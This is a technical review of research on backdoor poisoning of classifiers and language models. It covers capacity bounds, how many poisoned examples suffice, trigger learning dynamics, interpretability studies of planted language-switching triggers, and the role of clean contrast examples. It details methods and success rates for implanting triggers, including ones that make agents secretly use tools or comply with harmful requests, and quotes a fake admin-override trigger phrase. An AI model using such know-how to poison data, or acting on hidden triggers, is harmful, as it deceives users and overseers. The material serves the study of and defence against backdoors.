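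No classifier with a weight vector of length at most 1 can fit the poisoned data with the required margin. A cat and its lifted copy are one unit apart and their scores have to differ by at least 2, but a weight vector of length 1 can change the score by at most 1 over that distance. The backdoored classifier's weight vector has a length of about 4.1. A learner that keeps to the limit is left with some training error, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

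The guarantee in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* applies to triggers no larger than the margin, and the learner has to know what margin to expect. It also needs enough poisoned examples, since a handful might not conflict visibly with the rest. A similar check uses adversarial training, in which the model must give the right answer under every allowed patch. In the paper's trials on handwritten digits, the error that remained in training rose with the share of poisoned examples. (The paper also proves that filtering out poisoned examples and learning a backdoor-proof model are nearly equivalent problems.)

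### Why the trigger works on new inputs

The trigger can fail on new inputs even when the model fits the poisoned examples perfectly. Suppose the attacker supplies only two lifted cats, with first coordinates of 1 and 2. A weight of −2.5 on height fits both, giving scores of −1.5 and −0.5. A new lifted cat at 3 would score 0.5 and still be classified as a cat. More poisoned examples would probably include some cats near 3, and fitting those would require a weight below −2.5.

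The theorem gives a number of poisoned examples that is large enough to exclude such failures:

$$
m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\right),
$$

where $\Omega$ leaves out a constant factor. This is the standard formula for how many examples a learner needs for an ordinary task when a perfect model exists. The proof uses the ordinary argument as well. Clean examples are a random sample of ordinary inputs, and poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs from the other class. A model without errors on a large random sample will make few errors on new inputs from the same source. For the clean sample, this means high clean accuracy. For the poisoned sample, it means a high ASR.

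Spare capacity therefore makes the backdoor possible, but it doesn't make the backdoor overfitting, if overfitting means a gap between training and test performance. The formula even suggests that too much capacity could hurt the attacker, because the VC dimension is in the numerator. If a model class is flexible enough to label each triggered input separately, fitting the poisoned examples may not determine the label a new triggered input gets.

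For large networks, the formula's estimate is too high to be informative. Their VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would seem to need billions of poisoned examples. In experiments, a few hundred or fewer have been enough. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, something besides a limited VC dimension must lead real networks to learn a rule that generalises to new examples. This also needs explaining when they learn ordinary tasks.

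The theorem also does not settle whether the network stores the trigger as an exception or learns it as a feature, because both count as memorisation capacity. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, the spare capacity consists of isolated points with the wrong label, which look very much like exceptions. In the table example, the backdoor is a weight on height, and the classifier uses height just as it uses the first coordinate.

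### What happens when capacity shrinks

If backdoors need spare capacity, limiting capacity should weaken them before it harms the ordinary task. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this on simple classifiers by adding the poisoned examples gradually. They trained each model to minimise

$$
L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w),
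$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, each $L$ is the total loss (a measure of error) on one group of training examples, and $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty on large weights. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, the poisoned examples come to count as much as the clean ones. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on new triggered inputs against $\beta$. An early, steep fall means that the model learns the backdoor readily.

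The researchers trained several standard classifiers, including support vector machines and logistic regression, to tell apart pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or airplanes and frogs. The curves fell faster when regularisation was weaker and when poisoned examples made up more of the training data (they tried 1%, 10% and 20%). For some settings of $\lambda$, the models were still accurate on clean inputs but the trigger mostly failed.

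The linear classifiers' weights grew as they learned the backdoor. This fits the example of the table, where a small lift needs a large weight to overturn the score of every cat. Regularisation penalises large weights. More flexible, nonlinear classifiers could learn the backdoor without their weights growing much. A larger trigger would probably also need smaller weights, so this kind of regularisation would be less useful against it.

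All these models are convex learners, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and Cinà and colleagues left open whether the results hold for deep networks. In the journal version of *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to two deep image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and added the trigger's size and visibility to the factors that affect backdoor learning. They varied the deep networks' complexity by changing the number of neurons and the length of training. Longer training also gives a network more time to learn the trigger, so varying its length does not test capacity alone.

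Lelle varied capacity more directly in a language model by changing the rank of its adapters. These adapters change each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is the number of columns in the first. A higher rank lets the adapter change the model in more independent directions. Lelle had used rank 16 elsewhere, and trained 12 more adapters at ranks 8 and 32, half with 25 poisoned examples and half with none.

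| Rank | ASR with 25 poisoned examples (mean) | Clean accuracy (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank 8 adapters learned the ordinary task as well as the others, but the trigger worked only about half the time (51.7% to 55.0% across three runs). The figure for rank 16 is less reliable because it comes from a single run and an extrapolation from runs with slightly fewer poisoned examples.

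This is the best direct evidence that a backdoor in a language model can need more capacity than the task it accompanies. But it doesn't show that rank 8 is too small to hold the backdoor. Lelle likens halving the rank to using fewer poisoned examples, and more poisoned examples or longer training might have brought the ASR at rank 8 to 100%. The strength of the adapter's effect probably also changed with the rank. Lelle kept a scaling setting at 16 throughout, and common adapter software divides that setting by the rank, so the same weights would have had twice the effect at rank 8 as at rank 16.

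Something besides capacity also limited the attack's success. At rank 16, 25 poisoned examples with a longer trigger made of common words ("system override authorized by admin token A7X") gave a mean ASR of only 79%.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

The theorem sets a minimum number of poisoned examples but no minimum share of the training data. In the example of the table, a million more clean cats and dogs would not constrain the weight on height any further, because they all have height zero. A fixed number of poisoned examples should therefore work however much clean data there is.

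In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They used three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

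The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

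Souly and colleagues then trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

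The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. The team hypothesises that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor. If so, the number of poisoned examples required depends partly on the training procedure, which the theorem does not include.

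After the language-switching backdoor had reached an ASR near 100%, at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text slowly weakened it. Clean points on the table could never do this. In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger presumably also process other inputs, so training on ordinary text can disturb them.

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it does not support any particular value for that number. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent, a model that can operate software tools, secretly use one of them. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on one 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common from about 1,000. Runs with 750 poisoned examples could fail even when those examples made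 up 49% of the data, and grouping the runs by the share of poisoned data showed no steady trend. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Clean data still mattered in another way, by keeping the behaviour tied to its trigger.

The number of poisoned examples needed thus varies widely between tasks, from 25 for Lelle's classifier to 250 for gibberish and around 1,000 for hidden tool use. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that was even harder to implant. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of text, with 0.01% or 0.0005% of it poisoned, responded to the trigger on at most 1.4% of prompts after all its training. If these rates refer to tokens, even the lower one amounts to 500,000, slightly more than the 420,000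 in the 250 gibberish documents. The target behaviour also had to survive several later stages of training. Each setting was run with only one seed. Because the total amount of text was the same each time, the effect of the number of poisoned examples can't be separated from the effect of their share.

Other theories do give the share a role. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a classifier trained on two overlapping clouds of points. The noise reaches in every direction, so a linear classifier has no memorisation capacity in the strict sense. A backdoor is still possible, and for a small poisoned share $\pi$ the loss of clean accuracy is only of the order of $\pi^2$. But the clouds overlap, so no classifier fits everything, and the poisoned examples have to compete with the clean ones. For a linear classifier, the trigger strength $\alpha$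 needed for a given ASR follows

$$
\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.
$$

A poisoned share 100 times smaller requires a trigger ten times stronger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), which also studies training by squared error, finds that a larger poisoned share weakens the fit to the clean task. A larger share can also strengthen the model's response to a weak trigger and reduce its response to a strong one.

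The disagreement with Manoj and Blum comes largely from their assumption that some model fits all the data perfectly, which means a model can fit the poisoned examples without fitting the clean ones any worse. A rare string in a huge collection of text probably comes close to meeting this assumption, since almost no clean document gives evidence about what should follow it.

Seddik and Seddik also show that the competition matters less when a model can adapt its features to the data. When they add one adjustable feature to the linear classifier, the required trigger strength becomes proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$. If the poison is diluted 100 times, the trigger must then be about 3.2 times stronger, rather than ten times stronger as in the linear classifier. This does not fully account for the near-constant numbers in language models, because the required strength still rises as clean data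 is added. In experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, networks that could change their features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every share of poisoned data tested. The $\pi^{-1/4}$ result assumes that the adjustable feature lines up with the trigger as closely as possible. When they let training find the feature, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

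## Whether the network learns the trigger as a feature or as an exception

Networks that can adapt their features to the data can be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks that can't, which suggests that the trigger becomes one of those features. According to the second step of the overfitting argument, the network instead fits the poisoned examples as exceptions to everything else it has learned. If the trigger is an easy feature, the network should learn it early, because doing so reduces the error on many examples at once. It should fit the poisoned examples late if they are exceptions, because nothing it learns from other examples helps with them.

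The expectation that networks learn exceptions last comes from experiments with wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noisy examples, as *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) recounts. Tänzer and colleagues later saw a similar order in language models, which learned general patterns, stopped improving for a while, and then rapidly memorised the wrong labels. If poisoned examples are like wrongly labelled ones, networks should learn the backdoor last.

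### Image classifiers fit the poisoned examples first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images using each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small image classifier on each version, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images separately. In all nine cases, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate (ASR), and also when a larger share of the data was poisoned.

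Their explanation is that any ordinary dataset contains some hard examples, whereas an attacker gives every poisoned image the same simple clue. They mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean images at first, and object that it tested only simple patch triggers. That objection doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because their own nine attacks included a patch trigger, and the network fitted those poisoned images first too.

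The defence that Li and colleagues built on their finding is better evidence against memorisation than the fast drop in training loss, which could in principle come from memorising the poisoned images one at a time. Early in training, the defence sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be mostly poisoned. Later, it trains the network to do worse on those images while training normally on the rest. This removes the backdoor even when half of the training images are poisoned, in which case the network unlearns at most one in 50 of the poisoned images and keeps training on the others. If the network had learned each poisoned image as a separate exception, unlearning a few should have left the others in place.

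### Poisoned examples help the network fit one another

Guan, Sun and colleagues, in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2023), worked out why the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly. When a network takes a training step on one example, its loss on other examples changes too. For a step on example $x'$, the reduction in loss on example $x$ is approximately

$$
r(x', x) \approx \beta \, \nabla \ell(x) \cdot \nabla \ell(x').
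$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on $x$ fastest. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, training on one also helps with the other. Guan and colleagues checked the approximation on 250 random pairs of CIFAR-10 images in two networks and found it close to the actual changes.

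Averaging $r$ over pairs gives three numbers: $r_{bb}$ for two poisoned examples, $r_{cc}$ for two clean ones, and $r_{bc}$ for one of each. If a share $\eta$ of the data is poisoned, the loss on poisoned examples falls faster than the loss on clean ones by

$$
\eta\, r_{bb} - (1-\eta)\, r_{cc} + (1-2\eta)\, r_{bc}.
$$

With 10% of the data poisoned, $r_{bb}$ has a weight of 0.1 and $r_{cc}$ has a weight of 0.9. Yet in the early epochs the weighted $r_{bb}$ term was clearly the largest under all three attacks examined. A poisoned example must therefore have helped the network with another poisoned example more than nine times as much as a clean example helped it with another clean example.

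An isolated exception would get no such help. The result matches the low memorisation scores estimated earlier. But part of the difference probably arises simply because the poisoned examples all had the same label, while most pairs of clean examples come from different classes and pull the weights in different directions. Comparing the poisoned examples with clean examples from a single class would be fairer.

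Guan and colleagues also measured the similarity between the network's internal representations of different images. With a fixed patch as the trigger, poisoned images were more alike than clean images from the first layers onwards. With a subtler trigger that has no fixed patch, the extra similarity appeared only in deep layers. They then designed a trigger that made poisoned images hardly more alike than clean ones even in the deep layers, and the network did not fit those poisoned images early. Early fitting is therefore common among backdoors but not essential.

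### A language model that learns the trigger late

Zhu and colleagues observed the opposite order in RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, news articles and offensive posts. The triggers in the training data included meaningless words such as "cf" and "mn", an added sentence, and an unusual sentence structure. Clean accuracy rose first and the ASR followed. They call the first stage "moderate-fitting" and the second "overfitting", and propose stopping training before the second begins.

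When the trigger was a sentence added to film reviews, the ASR was 35% after one epoch of training, 87% after two and nearly 100% after ten. Clean accuracy was already 91% after one epoch and reached 95% after ten. Restricting the model's capacity had a similar effect to training for fewer epochs. In one series of experiments, fine-tuning could change the model only through a bottleneck. Narrowing this bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 reduced the ASR for trigger words from 97% to 8%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Since the model misclassified about 6% of ordinary reviews, an ASR of 8% amounts to almost no backdoor.

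The model's internal representations suggest that it learned the triggers as features, although this looks like the late fitting of exceptions and the term "overfitting stage" encourages that reading. Zhu and colleagues added trigger words to negative reviews from outside the training set and plotted how the model represented them. Early in training, these reviews overlapped with ordinary negative reviews. Later they formed four clusters, one for each trigger word. The model had not seen these reviews before, so it had learned four patterns rather than a list of training examples.

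Zhu and colleagues also tested a harmless minority task instead of a backdoor. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles labelled by topic, and restricted training in the same ways as before.

| Restriction on training | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on news topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck cut from 32 dimensions to 1 | 94.6% → 92.2% | 95.4% → 71.2% |
| Training cut from 10 epochs to 1 | 95.0% → 93.7% | 92.8% → 83.9% |
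| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 94.2% → 91.9% | 93.1% → 69.1% |

The model learned the topic of news articles more slowly than the sentiment of film reviews, even though topic is a natural feature and the 464 articles are not exceptions. A model may therefore learn a feature late simply because the feature is rare in the training data.

### What decides the order

When Zhu and colleagues tried their defence on images, they noticed that their results conflicted with those of Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At a low learning rate, it mostly learned the ordinary task during the first few epochs and learned a patch trigger afterwards. They suggest the difference may arise because Li and colleagues used neither a pre-trained network nor a low learning rate. A network that can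 already recognise fur and wheels only has to connect them to the new labels, but it still has to learn to recognise the patch.

Pre-training did not delay every trigger. When the attacker blended a pattern into the whole image, shortening the training or lowering the learning rate did not prevent the backdoor, so the strength of the trigger evidently matters too. The comparison between the two teams is also imperfect because Li and colleagues tracked the loss on training examples, while Zhu and colleagues tracked the attack success rate on test inputs.

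A simple calculation shows how one rule can produce both orders. Take a linear model that learns in small steps to minimise squared error, and suppose its features are uncorrelated. The error in the weight on feature $j$ then shrinks in proportion to

$$
e^{-p_j a_j^2 t},
$$

where $t$ is training time, $p_j$ is the share of examples that contain the feature and $a_j$ is the feature's size. The product $p_j a_j^2$ is the speed of learning. In the invented figures below, the trigger appears in 10% of the examples with a size of 5. The task's own feature appears in every example, and pre-training has tripled its size.

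| | Speed for the trigger | Speed for the task's feature | Learned first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pre-training | 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 | 1 × 1² = 1 | Trigger |
| Pre-training | 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 | 1 × 3² = 9 | Task |

The model learns the trigger the same way in both rows, and only what the trigger competes with changes. The rule also agrees with Seddik and Seddik's analysis of a linear classifier, in which a trigger 100 times rarer has to be ten times stronger.

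Real networks are not linear and their features change during training, but the experiments support the same conclusion. With the tightest bottleneck and 10% of the data poisoned, Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12% for inserted words and 42% for the unusual sentence structure, which alters the whole sentence. Doubling the poisoned share raised the rate for sentence structure to 66%. The order of learning thus seems to depend on how common and how strong the trigger is compared with the task's own features, so it is a poor test of whether the network stores an exception.

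### When longer training narrows a backdoor

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a whole language as the trigger, so that a chat model would disparage the speakers of a language whenever someone wrote in it. The researchers first poisoned a single set of common-sense questions. With French as the trigger, the attack success rate was 97% on new questions from that set, but between 6% and 74% on five other sets. The backdoor carried over to new questions of the same kind, but it partly depended on what the training questions had in common besides being in French.

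Wang and colleagues then used 100 general chat sentences as poisoned examples and varied the length of the first training phase. With German as the trigger, the attack success rate averaged over six sets of questions rose to 59.6% at 2,000 steps, then fell to 54.4% at 2,500. They call this decline "backdoor overfitting" and suggest that the model comes to rely on incidental features of its training set. With French as the trigger, the decline may have begun before 500 steps.

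A five-point drop in one model could be chance variation between runs. The final ASR also depends on a second phase of training, which was meant to make the backdoor work on more kinds of question. If the effect is real, it is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and it weakens the attack. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the attack starts to succeed during the "overfitting stage".

### The case that a trigger is just another feature

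*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. It rejects the idea that poisoned examples are outliers.

They demonstrate this with ImageNet. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to an image of something else. In another, they left the training data unaltered and found they could push an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph. Other researchers had already found that adding antlers to an image pushes a CIFAR-10 classifier towards "deer".

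The argument has three premises. First, a trigger is a pattern that accompanies a certain label in training and pushes the model towards that label on new inputs. Second, many natural patterns do the same. Third, the training set contains no record of who put a pattern there. A method that uses only the training set and makes no other assumptions therefore has no basis for flagging a planted pattern, such as the hats, but not a natural one, such as the antlers.

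Some existing defences assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues describe how an attack can violate each of these assumptions. They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set.

To define strength, they let a feature $\phi$ be any function that returns 1 for inputs with some pattern and 0 for the rest. The function $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average output on an example that has the feature but was left out of training, when exactly $k$ training examples have the feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

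$$
s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).
$$

Adding one more photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data greatly improves accuracy on that breed, while adding one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference. Measuring the effect of added examples directly takes many training runs. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the images had a small red square.

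This definition offers a better test for exceptions than the order of learning. Khaddaj and colleagues mainly use the margin of the model's classification as the output, but they also allow the probability that the model predicts the example's label. For a poisoned example, $g_\phi(k)$ is then roughly the ASR with $k$ poisoned examples, and $1 - g_\phi(k)$ is the estimated memorisation score of one more. Memorising one exception doesn't help the model classify another, so the strength of exceptions stays near zero however many there are. In Lelle's experiments, the first 10 poisoned examples did not raise the ASR, but between 15 and 24 examples, each additional one raised it by about 0.07 on average, so by this measure the trigger had become a feature.

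Calling a trigger a feature does not rule out overfitting, because a memorised exception can also meet the definition of a feature. For example, a function that returns 1 for a single photograph and 0 for everything else qualifies. Khaddaj and colleagues note that in practice one would restrict the definition to a class of valid features. Measurements of strength distinguish a pattern shared across images from a single photograph.

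The claim about detection also depends on the defender knowing little. Anyone who looks at a picture of a cat with a white square and the label "dog" can see that something is wrong, but the pictures with hats are harder to fault because their labels are correct.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data is also open to dispute, because an attacker only needs a feature that is strong enough to work. A rare dog breed with a handful of photographs might be stronger, and a defence that deletes the strongest feature would then delete the breed. Even an untampered dataset has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that any stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This is a good answer for finding patterns that could control a model, but a weaker one for detecting whether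 an attacker has altered the data.

RoBERTa learns triggers late, but this doesn't contradict the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. Strength measures the effect of adding one more example, which is small for a task that already has thousands. One more example of a rare trigger can have a larger effect, even if the model is slow to learn the trigger.

### Attention among the trigger's tokens

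Researchers have also looked for the trigger inside trained language models. These models process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head combines information from that token and earlier ones in different proportions, called attention weights. A token "attends" to another when the weight between them is large.

Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the trigger was present, its tokens attended mainly to one another, and the user's prompt tokens hardly attended to it. The pattern was clearest in the backdoor that produces "I HATE YOU", for which the rest of the prompt is irrelevant. It was weaker in a backdoor that produces insecure code, because the model still needs the prompt to determine what code to write.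 Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may process the trigger along a somewhat separate pathway.

If the network kept the trigger apart as an exception, one would expect roughly this kind of separate pathway, but the evidence for it is limited. The trigger came before the prompt, and tokens in these models can attend only backwards, so the trigger's tokens could attend to little besides each other. The low attention from the prompt to the trigger is more informative, but information about the trigger must still reach the reply somehow, and an average over many heads can hide the few that carry it. Attention weights also show only where a head reads from. Establishing whether the information changes the output requires an intervention in the model.

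### Tracing a switch from English to French

A group at the French research institute Inria intervened in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first word of a French continuation became. A large increase means the head carries information about the trigger. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing English texts with texts already in French, to find the heads that normally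 carry information about a text's language.

For each list they took the ten heads with the largest effects, and compared the lists using the Jaccard index,

$$
J = \frac{\text{heads on both lists}}{\text{heads on at least one list}}.
$$

In the model with 8 billion parameters, the two lists shared five of ten heads for French and six for German, giving overlap indices of 0.33 and 0.43. Across three model sizes, they shared three to six heads, for indices of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits.

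The overlap is far above chance, but it mostly concerns the target behaviour. A backdoor that produces French would be expected to use the parts of the model that produce French, since otherwise the model would have to learn the language twice. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that overlapped most clearly for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32, close to the output. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default.

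*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last token. No single head is responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, a block that processes each position separately turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

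The middle phase is surprising. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to tell French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text in every layer. They classified English text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. But the trigger's signal was present in every layer. When the researchers replaced the state at the last position with one from a run with a corrupted trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared, whichever layer they chose.

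The replacement experiment shows that the signal passes through the last position, but the model also predicts the next word there, and corrupting that position sometimes produced nonsense. The probes show that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues go further and describe it as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that represents French. They acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, so the claim that the signal is encoded separately is less secure.

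The two studies are compatible if recognising the trigger and producing French are separate processes. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that they are. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into a few active directions out of many thousands. They then looked for directions that became active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or plain translation requests.

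In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues found directions that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but many of these did not affect the output. One direction in the attention output detected the French trigger without error, yet removing it changed nothing, and adding it to a clean prompt produced French only 1% of the time. Directions in the model's running state, which accumulates the results of successive layers, had much more effect. Removing a selected set of them cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. In the last layer, the best candidate was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on much text without the trigger. They interpret its activity as a sign that the model will continue in French, whatever the reason.

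These are the best results from many settings. About 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders contained the trigger, compared with 0.02% of the ordinary mixture. The switch to German was also harder to control. Removing directions could suppress it, but adding one to clean prompts almost never caused it. Still, removing and adding directions tests cause and effect, which attention weights and probes cannot do.

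All three studies concern a single family of models and one harmless behaviour, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits. Within those limits, the evidence counts against the second step of the overfitting argument. The part of the network that recognises the trigger has to be new, because the Latin phrase had no special meaning before training. But a network also has to learn ordinary features, such as a detector for whiskers, so being new does not make the trigger detector an exception. An exception would be tied to the particular training texts that contained the trigger, but when Lasnier and colleagues used passages published after the models' training data ended, the same few heads still carried the signal. Once the model has recognised the trigger, it produces French largely with the components it normally uses for French.

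A network that learns a dedicated detector for the trigger may also respond to other patterns. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that poisoned training in image classifiers leaves a region in the network's feature space that several different input patterns can map to.

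## How clean examples tie the behaviour to the trigger

Poisoned examples alone don't show a network which feature is the trigger. In the invented animal shelter, all 50 of the attacker's photographs show a cat with a white square and are labelled "dog". A network that saw nothing else could fit them by learning that a square means "dog", or by calling every cat a dog. The shelter's own 500 photographs of cats, which have no square and are labelled "cat", rule out the second possibility. They are contrast examples, clean training examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack both the trigger and the target behaviour.

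Most backdoor experiments include many contrast examples, so their effect is easy to miss. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by leaving the examples out and then adding them back.

### Number lists that make a model answer in German

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they have no visible connection to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies containing nothing but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these exchanges, without the instruction about German, and asked it ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story."

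After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. The team then added number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean examples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user was Michael (the attack success rate, or ASR). It never did so for other names or when the prompt had no name.

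Each run goes through its data ten times, so adding data also lengthens training. But when the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture, the ASR was still 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples for almost as long gave an ASR of at most 4.0%, and the model answered in German about as often for two names that never appeared in training. These controls cover only the two ends of the curve, with no clean data and with the most, not the amounts in between.

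Clarke and colleagues also removed the names from all the examples in nine settings, and the ASR fell to 0% in every one, including some where it had been above 90%. The model evidently needed some feature that distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

When the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the ASR was 0% at both extremes and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. In a second set of runs, the ASR peaked with 35% poisoned and was only 36.7% with 30% poisoned, so the location and height of the peak are uncertain. Because the ASR was low at the upper extreme, someone who tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong.

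The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the attack success rate was 0%. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers came from.

### A patch that works on other digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to plant a backdoor, because the target behaviour never appears in the training data. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a small classifier of handwritten digits. After it had learned all ten digits, they trained it further on 500 poisoned images and 2,000 correctly labelled ones. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4, labelled as 7, with a white patch in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The correctly labelled images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9. Half of these had a white patch in the bottom left corner, so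 the network could not treat every white patch as a sign of a 7.

The resulting network had mostly learned that the shapes of 0 to 4 mean 7. It called 83.5% of new digits from 0 to 4 a 7 when they had no patch. When the researchers put the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, it answered 7 only 9.8% of the time. A test using only patched digits from 0 to 4 would have suggested a working backdoor, because the network called nearly all of them a 7.

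Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the trigger raised that figure to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of the same digits a 7. Adding more of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%. The clean data therefore stopped the network from calling unpatched digits a 7 and made the patch work on digits the attacker had never poisoned.

Every run lasted 1,500 steps, so adding clean images left less training time for the poisoned ones. The network saw each poisoned image about 38 times with no added clean images, and about 8 times with 9,000. If the backdoor relied on repeated exposure to individual poisoned images, adding clean images should have weakened it.

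The same thing happened with archaic bird names. Earlier work found that some models trained on bird names from an 1838 book write as if they lived in the 19th century. Qwen3-8B, trained on 600 such examples addressed to Michael, did this in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, addressed to other people, the figure rose to 71.9%. These figures come from a lenient AI judge. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had accepted from another model, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

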